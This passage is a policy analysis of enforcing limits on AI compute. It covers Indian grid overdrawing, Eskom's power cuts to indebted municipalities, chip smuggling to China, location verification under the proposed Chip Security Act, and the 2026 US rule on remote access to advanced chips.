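The frequency-based charge for taking extra power gave little warning of the collapses. Just before them, the frequency was 49.68 hertz on the first day and 49.84 on the second, so the charge was far from its maximum. Frequency measures the balance of supply and demand across the grid, and it can be almost normal while one critical line is dangerously overloaded.

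The northern states also had automatic switches that were supposed to disconnect customers when the frequency dropped suddenly. They should have been able to shed about 10,000 megawatts, well over the 5,800 the region lost when it separated from the rest of the grid, but they shed very little. The committee believed the switches could have saved the grid if they had worked, and it told the states' transmission companies to enable them immediately.

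Sources disagree about how much blame the disobedient states deserve. The committee said that no single factor caused the blackouts, but it listed excessive drawing of power and the weak response to orders among the causes. Frontline's *Behind the collapse* (2012) argued that states broke their schedules all the time, and that the dispatchers should have isolated some lines or brought in more power. The committee's account partly supports this criticism, because a secure grid should survive the loss of one line. The blackouts probably required both the states' disobedience and poor planning by the people giving the orders.

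### Warnings, fines and direct control after 2012

Mohan's *CERC cracks whip, to check overdrawls* (2012) reported that on the day of the second blackout, CERC directed the regional centre to open feeders itself if states disobeyed. By March 2013 the centre was sometimes doing so. But it controlled only high-voltage lines, and it warned in the hearing recorded in CERC's *Petition No. 249/MP/2012* (2013) that opening them could cut off essential services. A state's staff could spare a hospital by choosing a different feeder, which the regional centre often could not do.

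CERC also tried to pressure individual officials, saying shortly before the blackouts that the officers in charge of the state bodies would be personally liable for disobedience. Those who attended a later hearing did not deny it, according to CERC's *Petition No. 176/Suo-motu/2012* (2012). In 2015 the regulator fined the heads of grid bodies in several northern states 100,000 rupees each for breaking the grid code, and at least one of the fines led to an appeal, Indian Kanoon's records show.

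Frequency control has improved greatly, and the permitted range narrowed from 49.5 to 50.2 hertz in 2012 to 49.90 to 50.05 hertz by 2022. But when hot weather and coal shortages strained the northern grid in spring 2022, states again drew too much power. CERC's *Order in Petition No. 156/MP/2022* (2023) records 1,146 warnings to seven states and territories in less than eight weeks. In 234 cases (20%), the recipient had not reduced its excess by even one megawatt 10 to 15 minutes later.

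A one-megawatt reduction is a very lenient test of compliance, and a stricter test gives a much worse result. The rules forbade drawing any excess power while the grid frequency was below 49.85 hertz, and the regional centre issued 668 of its warnings in those conditions. In 425 of those cases (64%), the recipient was still drawing too much 10 to 15 minutes later. Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh were also selling electricity on the market during the same weeks.

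The regional centre used its direct power to open feeders only 25 times, presumably because it still could not choose precisely who would lose electricity. CERC ordered the states to follow an action plan, including automatic systems for reducing demand, but imposed no fines. To punish disobedience, an authority must be able to prove that it gave a clear order, and here the states had some reasonable excuses. Two said that some warnings never arrived, and CERC found that the regional centre had skipped steps in its own warning procedure and left the grid's frequency out of its messages.

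India still charges for departures from the schedule. At the end of 2024, the charges remained linked to frequency, and there were limits on how much a state could deviate (Grid-India, *Power System Operation and DSM*, 2024). That year, CERC found that power generators were treating the system as a market (Garg and Harikrishna, *Key Amendments*, 2024). Power Line's *Revising the Rules* (2026) reports a draft change that would base the charges on daily market prices. This could make breaking the schedule less profitable, but states could still choose to pay rather than comply.

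### Eskom and its indebted municipalities

Most South African households in towns and cities buy their electricity from a municipality, which buys it in bulk from Eskom and adds a markup. Many municipalities have fallen behind on their payments, and together they now owe more than 110 billion rand (about $6.6 billion), according to pv magazine's *Debt-laden South African municipalities may turn to solar-plus-battery backup solutions* (2026). Eskom has warned that the debt could triple within five years. An energy consultant told the magazine that it has grown by more than 16% a year since 2023, when the government began a debt relief programme. At 16%, the debt would roughly double in five years, so tripling would require faster growth.

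In March 2026 Eskom began the legal steps needed to interrupt supply to about 14 indebted municipalities. (Municipalities nationwide owe 110 billion rand, but allAfrica's *South Africa's Power Utility Eskom Wants to Cut Electricity to Municipalities* wrongly attributes the whole sum to these 14.) Eskom planned to start with outages at set times. If a municipality still didn't pay, Eskom would throttle its supply to match its payments, so the municipality could get more power by paying more.

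One of the indebted municipalities, Dr Beyers Naudé in the rural Karoo region, owed 532 million rand. Over three years Eskom had supplied it with electricity worth 588 million rand and received 55 million, or 9%. Eskom wanted it to sign an agreement to buy electricity in advance and planned power cuts that would rise to 14 hours a day in three of its towns.

The municipality went to court, and in June 2026 Judge Justin Laing provisionally blocked the cuts until a court could review Eskom's decision. Daily Maverick's *Makhanda high court halts drastic Eskom power cuts for troubled Karoo municipality* (2026) reports that Laing called the failure to pay unacceptable but found that the cuts threatened residents' constitutional rights, including those to healthcare and clean water. The municipality had told him that sewage pumps and boreholes would stop working.

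Eskom met this obstacle earlier, after it reduced the electricity supply to two other municipalities, Ngwathe and Lekwa, in 2020. Residents won a temporary court order restoring the supply, and the Constitutional Court upheld that order in 2022.

Eskom's threats have produced little from the 14 municipalities. It gave them until 1 September to sign distribution agreements or face possible power interruptions (Slabbert, 2026, *Multiple municipalities risk Eskom power cuts as deals remain unsigned*). None had signed by the day before the deadline (Zwane, 2026, *14 Municipalities Face Eskom Power Cut Risk As September Deadline Nears*). Three weeks later, nothing had come of a prepaid agreement announced earlier (Slabbert, 2026, *Are Eskom's solutions for municipal debt faltering?*).

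Johannesburg, a much richer city, reportedly reached an agreement with Eskom by July, amid concern that the utility might interrupt supply to paying customers. A civil society group demanded that all information about the city's debt be made public (Burger, 2026, *Outa calls for all Eskom-Joburg information to be made public*). The threat may have helped to produce the deal, but we would need the terms and a record of payments to know how much Eskom gained.

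A power cut-off can enforce compliance only if the target is able to comply. Besides its difficulty in the courts, Eskom has the problem that cutting power can make a poor municipality less able to pay. Electricity sales provided 26% of municipal revenue in the first half of 2023. The economist Roula Inglesi-Lotz argues in allAfrica that cuts would make it harder for residents to earn a living and pay their bills. They would also encourage people who can afford solar panels and batteries to leave the grid, and the municipality would lose some of its best customers.

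But Eskom cannot supply towns for free indefinitely. It says unpaid bills leave it short of money for coal and maintenance, which puts paying customers' supply at risk. Prepayment would stop the debt from growing, but a municipality whose residents cannot pay would then run out of electricity without anyone ordering a cut.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Chinese miners | Indian states | South African municipalities |
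|---|---|---|---|
| **Who operates the switch** | Local power companies | State and distribution staff; regional centres can open some high-voltage lines | Eskom |
| **Who suffers from a cut** | Mostly mine owners and businesses that supply them | Residents and businesses on the disconnected feeders | Residents, including those who have paid |
| **What limits its use** | Local suppliers who miss or tolerate hidden mines | State politics, weak penalties and risk to essential services | Courts and risk to essential services |
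| **Other supply** | Sites abroad or hidden connections | Extra power from the market or local plants, if available | Solar panels and batteries for those who can afford them |

Eskom controls its switch most directly, yet it has probably achieved the least. China had to rely on local companies but achieved much more, partly because disconnecting a mine doesn't cut off anyone's water. Direct control solves the problem of disobedient intermediaries, but the authority must still be willing to harm the people it disconnects.

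Some of the demands were also harder to meet than others. A Chinese power company could carry out the ban without a miner's cooperation, and an Indian state could reduce its use within an hour if its officials chose to, but Dr Beyers Naudé would have to find money it says it doesn't have. Comparing the three cases therefore can't isolate the effect of who controls the switch, and they don't show how often power cuts succeed in general.

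### What carries over to data centres

An AI data centre resembles a Bitcoin mine more than a town, but it is much more expensive. Mining facilities cost roughly $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt and AI facilities about $8 million to $15 million, according to figures from the investment firm CoinShares that Frances reported in *Bitcoin News Today*. A 100-megawatt AI site would therefore cost $800 million to $1.5 billion, compared with at most $100 million for a mine. Frances also notes that mining can tolerate interruptions that would be unacceptable for AI services that run almost continuously.

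A power cut should therefore hurt an AI company more than a miner, and the company would find moving harder. But the company would also have more reason to pay for backup power. Large training runs would be hard to hide, but running finished models is easier to divide among small sites. Ten hidden sites drawing one megawatt each could power about 8,000 H100s in total and provide a useful service, although the owner would still have to obtain the chips.

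China's experience also suggests that an authority should not rely on internet addresses to check whether AI computing has stopped. Users of a hidden model could connect through a server in another country, much as the miners did. Electricity meters would be a better guide at sites without their own generators. India's logbooks show why an authority should read the meters itself instead of accepting a local official's report.

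Local officials who valued a data centre's taxes and jobs could obstruct a cut-off. They would have fewer opportunities than India's states did, because a large data centre may depend on one or two grid connections, and a Texas utility can already disconnect some sites remotely. A central authority could put its own staff at a few dozen substations much more easily than it could supervise every feeder in northern India. It would need the legal power to do so. In the United States, states regulate retail electricity, and governors who opposed the cut-off would probably challenge it in court.

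Courts might be less sympathetic to an AI company facing a power cut than to a Karoo town whose boreholes would stop working, unless the cut also disabled services such as hospital software.

Eskom's failures are weak evidence that a power cut couldn't compel a large AI developer. Unlike a municipality with no money, a developer that refused to admit inspectors could usually comply, and its owners would bear much more of the loss from a cut. Johannesburg's reported deal is a closer comparison, but it concerned a debt the city could pay in instalments. A company that hands over its model weights cannot take them back if the authority later breaks the agreement, so it has more reason to refuse.

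## Smuggled chips and the attempt to track them

A hidden data centre needs chips as well as electricity, and a large share of the AI chips in China arrived there illegally. Congress is close to passing a law that would make it easier to notice when exported chips go missing. This would help catch smugglers, but the law wouldn't require any way to turn off the chips they have already delivered.

### Who enforces the chip controls

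Since October 2022, anyone who sends advanced AI chips to China has needed a US licence. The rule also covers resale, so a Malaysian company that buys Nvidia servers legally still needs a licence to ship them on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, has revised the list of restricted chips several times. In January 2026 it set conditions for licensing Nvidia's H200, including independent checks, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. BIS still doesn't allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China.

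Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that BIS is short of money and staff. It can't reliably follow chips after export, so it depends on the companies that sell them. Nvidia's chips often pass through a server maker, such as Supermicro, and sometimes a reseller. Each company in the chain should notice an order that makes no sense, but it loses the sale if it asks too many questions. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear use for.

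Usually, a shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, and someone then relabels them and ships them to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. American investigators therefore need help from officials in the countries the chips pass through. BIS agents, for example, worked with Singapore's police when they inspected the cloud company Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore's investigators need help too, and Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the country's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 of only limited cooperation from Supermicro, which disputes this. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so Chinese police have no reason to help.

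### The largest cases

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the largest prosecution so far, against a co-founder of Supermicro and two other men. Prosecutors allege that an intermediary in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. They have not given a total for the amount smuggled. Some news reports use the $2.5 billion figure, which may not be far wrong, because most of the servers went on to China, according to the indictment.

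The intermediary is unlikely to have kept the servers. Grunewald notes that the reported buyer, a company in Bangkok, would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors also say the defendants used replica servers to deceive inspectors.

In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against the owner of another technology company (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The table adds large cases from Singapore and Taiwan and a smaller American one, with figures from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

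| Case | Alleged quantity | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Three people linked to Supermicro, US (2026) | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million sent to China | Charged |
| Owner of Earthmade Computer, US (2026) | More than $300 million | Charged |
| Aperia, Singapore | About 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million | Chief executive pleaded not guilty |
| Nine people in Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Accused |
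| Hao Global, US (2025) | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how much smuggling they have stopped, since most of the shipments had already arrived.

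Megaspeed could be one of the biggest smuggling cases, or not a smuggling case at all. The Singapore-based company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the Justice Department is investigating but has announced no charges.

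### How many chips reached China

CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

Epoch AI's later estimate covers the period to the end of 2025. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, which counts a faster chip as more than one H100. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It got there by two methods:

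- The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then subtracts an allowance for false or overstated allegations and scales up the rest to include undetected smuggling. The median result is 530,000.
- The second starts in China, multiplying the number of dealers in banned chips by their likely sales. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median result is 700,000.

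The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of diverted chips. With the same known cases, the total would be eight times as high at 10% as at 80%. Megaspeed alone accounts for about 111,000 of the 282,000 known H100-equivalents. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China, and if Nvidia really has found them all, the known total falls to about 171,000.

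*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) uses customs records as a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion paid for the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a large part of the total from a single country. Studies of individual shipments find far less. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used public records to identify several routes into China, but Diario TI reports that the 50 diverted shipments in the study were worth only $13.4 million.

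A higher estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this into as many as 1.5 million Blackwell chips by assuming that the chips use all the power. At the earlier figure of 1.25 kilowatts for each H100, 1.5 gigawatts would support 1.2 million H100s. This is within Epoch AI's range, but newer chips do more work per watt, so the true number of H100 equivalents could be well above that range. SemiAnalysis hasn't published the number of chips, so it is hard to say how much the two estimates disagree.

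### Smuggled chips compared with legal supply

Epoch AI's median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. China had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggling increased its supply by about 55%. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would be the majority. But the median estimate is only about 3% of the world's compute, roughly as much as xAI had. Smuggling has therefore weakened the export controls a great deal, but it has not closed China's compute gap with the United States.

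According to Epoch AI's figures, smuggled chips also provided about three times as much processing power as Nvidia's legal H20s. But the H20s may have added more capacity than all the smuggled chips for running finished models, which depends more on memory.

Legal sales of better chips have been small. The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences. Nvidia has since stopped selling them there. If Chinese companies cannot get enough good chips legally, they will presumably keep paying smugglers. In one case in Epoch AI's data, about 2,000 chips that cost $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million.

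### Finding a chip by its response time

Location verification is a check that a chip is in or near the place where its owner may use it. Satellite navigation is unsuitable because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and people can fake them. The leading alternative measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
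2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip.
4. The server works out the farthest the chip could be, given how fast signals travel.

The last step is a short calculation:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 2,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. The message has to go out and back in that time, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 1,900 kilometres away. Radio signals travel faster through the air, at about 300,000 kilometres a second, but even they would allow a distance of only 1,500 kilometres.

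A smuggler cannot get round this by putting a relay in Malaysia that forwards the question to a chip in China, because the trip to China and back would add a detectable delay. Replaying recorded replies would not work either, because each question contains a new number.

### What network delay does to precision

Real messages follow cables along indirect routes and wait in network equipment, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance.

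Suppose a chip is 300 kilometres from the server, but the cable between them is 450 kilometres long. The signal spends 4.5 milliseconds in the cable there and back, and the equipment adds another four. The total of 8.5 milliseconds correctly places the chip within 850 kilometres of the server, but that limit is nearly three times the actual distance.

Delaying a chip's replies can only make it look farther away than it is. An owner who deliberately slows them therefore makes it harder to prove that the chip is where it should be. Mulligan notes that a slow enough reply would be consistent with almost any place on Earth, which would itself be a warning sign.

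This method works best in countries far from China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delay could easily take that long. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That would be enough for Hanoi, but a signal travels 32 kilometres and back in about a third of a millisecond, so the server would have to be close and the connection very good.

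The method has two weaknesses that better timing can't fix. The first is that it locates a chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, so someone who copied the key could have another device respond in the chip's place. James Petrie, who proposed the off-switches described earlier, told Mulligan that the key on Nvidia's chips is very small and difficult to remove. A state might succeed with a few chips, but thousands would be much harder. The second weakness is that a chip can only respond when it is switched on and connected. The Megaspeed chips that Nvidia says it found in warehouses would presumably not have responded, just like smuggled ones.

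### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The original House text, in the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

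The later text is more flexible. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the annual defence bill in June that gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data centre chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several mechanisms:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American or otherwise reliable company that all the chips are accounted for
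- location checks by response time, using software or firmware
- anything else that shows with significant confidence that the chips have not gone to a forbidden country

The department could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The rules would not apply to chips in the United States. The department could waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips.

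Under one clause, nothing in the bill directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area.) The clause doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding an off-switch, and another clause preserves the department's powers under other laws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, therefore goes too far when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

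The act is not yet law, but it probably will be soon. By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The version the House had passed had no comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Congressional leaders have since agreed to put the act in the final bill. The last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to pass the bill and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

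### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that could meet part of the requirement. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool for customers and made it generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's servers collects information about the chips and sends it to Nvidia, but cannot change how the chips work. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to estimate where chips are.

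An opt-in tool has limited use against smuggling because smugglers will not opt in. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate three days later. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not announced penalties for refusing.

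The software runs on more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, they would make up less than 2% of the world's AI compute. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works on the H100's generation but provides cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only on the two newer generations. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's generation made up about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024.

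### The dispute over cost, security and effectiveness

Supporters say tracking would be cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, though renting existing cloud servers could cost less. The estimates leave out the cost of staff to investigate every alarm, which may well be larger. Still, the total would be small compared with $510 million worth of servers diverted in a few weeks.

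The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says the company's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Researchers have also demonstrated response-time checks on H100s. After the launch of Fleet Intelligence, it is difficult to argue that tracking is infeasible, though nobody has tested it on a large scale against determined smugglers.

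The security objection is stronger against some mechanisms than others. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the required mechanisms could give attackers new ways in. Much of its concern is about functions that would monitor a chip's work, slow it down or disable it, but the current draft of the act doesn't order the department to require these functions. A response-time check doesn't reveal the customer's data or the chip's exact location. Still, any code that answers outside messages can have flaws, and foreign customers may not trust American assurances. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about tracking and back doors. If enough buyers turned to Huawei, the United States would lose some of the control it was trying to strengthen.

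The most serious doubts about the bill's effectiveness concern the choice of mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so a company that knows the date could move equipment before the inspectors arrive. The replica servers in the Supermicro case suggest this worry is realistic. Written statements from companies with something to hide would be weaker still, if the department accepted them. It would be much better to combine response-time checks for chips in use with surprise inspections for chips in storage or repair, which the bill permits but doesn't require.

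### What detection adds without an off-switch

A diverted chip that fails a location check will keep working. Its new owner in China is beyond the reach of American courts and may not care that BIS knows about the diversion. Unless the chip also needs a licence that expires, detection can only help by deterring or stopping the people who would supply the next shipment.

What matters most is how quickly officials detect diversion. If a reseller diverts 5,000 chips every three months and officials find out after two years, it will have diverted 40,000. If a location check exposes the first batch within three months and Nvidia stops selling to the reseller, the loss is 5,000. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia didn't put the company on its "no sell" list until June 2025. Monthly location checks could have shown much earlier whether there was anything to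 investigate.

Location checks would also help a small agency decide which chips to inspect. Suppose American companies have exported a million chips, and smugglers have diverted 30,000 of them. An inspector who picks chips at random will find that 3% are missing. Now suppose that none of the diverted chips responds to this month's check, and that 2% of the others (19,400) also fail to respond because they are broken or switched off. About 61% of the unresponsive chips are then smuggled, so inspecting only those would uncover about 20 times as many smuggled chips per inspection. Officials could do even better by starting with customers whose chips all stopped responding at the same time.

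In the earlier model of compliance, a location check raises p, the probability that the authority detects a violation. This could be enough to deter a reseller in Singapore, who risks losing a business and going to prison. The buyer in China mainly faces higher prices and less reliable deliveries, and still has no reason to return the chips or accept any limit on their use.

Mulligan suggests geofencing as a further step, because BIS may not have the staff to act on the results of the checks. Geofencing would turn location verification into an off-switch, and would require more extensive changes to the chips. Without it, the main penalty for a Chinese company that buys smuggled chips is that it may have trouble buying more.

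## Getting computing power or capability by another route

A company that cannot buy the chips it wants, even from a smuggler, may be able to rent them abroad. It could also train a model on many small clusters, find methods that need less computing, buy chips from a domestic manufacturer, or download a published model. These substitutes suit very different purposes. One server can run a published model, for example, but training a leading model over the internet would take hundreds of sites.

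### Renting chips in another country

Until recently, Chinese developers could apparently rent chips abroad that nobody could legally sell them. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia's chips and rent them to a company in Beijing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened.

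Nobody has a good figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents but lists remote access as one of the main uncertainties.

Renting is the fastest of the five substitutes because the chips are already installed and running. At the illustrative price used earlier, $2.50 per chip-hour, 2,000 chips would cost $3.6 million a month. But spare capacity is scarce, and a rented cluster can replace a lost one only as long as its owner is willing to ignore the authority that imposed the first cut-off.

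### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS restricted this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers access by companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, and by any subsidiary whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

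The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so a customer reaches the limit with about 758 of them.

The rule depends on data centres checking who is really renting their chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects the chip supplier to keep records of these checks, including whether a restricted company indirectly owns or controls the customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the data centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule also covers customers that train models for a restricted company or provide models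 to it, so the company can't avoid the rule by using a middleman.

Chips already in place can also need a licence. Data centres that were serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. If they don't, they risk losing access to future American chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That threat is serious for a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less serious for one that can use Huawei's in its next data centre.

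BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company will use them and the supplier reports each month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

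The limit still leaves room for useful work. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, whose processors are about as fast as the H100's, so a company that rented 758 H100s could do the same computing but would take about 2.7 times as long. It could also rent just under the limit from several providers. The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres that share a workload, which seems to include a training run spread across them. But a company serving customers from ten unconnected data centres might stay within the law with over 7,000 chips. Even for a shared training run, no single provider would see the total unless the providers compared their records.

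The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which would make three years of ordinary business a violation. A data centre operator that challenged the rule in court would have a reasonable case.

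Congress may settle the question. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Mondaq, but it has not become law. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions against remote access, and congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported on 4 December. If those provisions stay in the final text, the Commerce Department will have a much stronger legal basis for controlling remote access.

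### Spreading training over many sites

A developer that can only get small clusters might try to train one model across all of them. This is difficult because in ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, which takes extremely fast connections. With low-communication methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The sites training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (learned numbers), needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes, Ansari notes.

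Suppose each site sends one byte per parameter at each synchronisation. A model of INTELLECT-1's size would then require each site to send 10 gigabytes every 38 minutes, or about 35 megabits a second, which a good home connection can handle. A model with a trillion parameters would need 3.5 gigabits a second. A data centre can buy a connection that fast, but each site would also need enough chips to hold and train a complete copy of the model. The simplest version of the method therefore works for a group of medium-sized data centres but not for thousands of people with gaming computers.

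The largest of these runs are still tiny. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 10²² operations. According to research Ansari cites, start-ups training models across continents had not gone beyond about 10 billion parameters in 2025. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly eight times as many as INTELLECT-1.

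Outside estimates of the computation used to train Grok 4, a leading model that xAI released in July 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about a thousand times as many as for Covenant-72B, and developers have since built much larger clusters.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | 42,000 | $100,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 330,000 | $0.8 million |
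| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 347 million | $870 million |

The last two columns show what the same number of operations would cost on rented H100s, not what the developers paid. They are based on the assumption that an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about a fifth of its peak.

A restricted company could attempt a training run the size of Grok 4's by renting 758 H100s at each of many data centres. Finishing in 90 days would take about 210 sites, even if the slow connections between them did not reduce efficiency. If the connections halved efficiency, the company would need about 420 sites or twice as long. It would have to deceive all the providers about its identity, and one of them might well notice.

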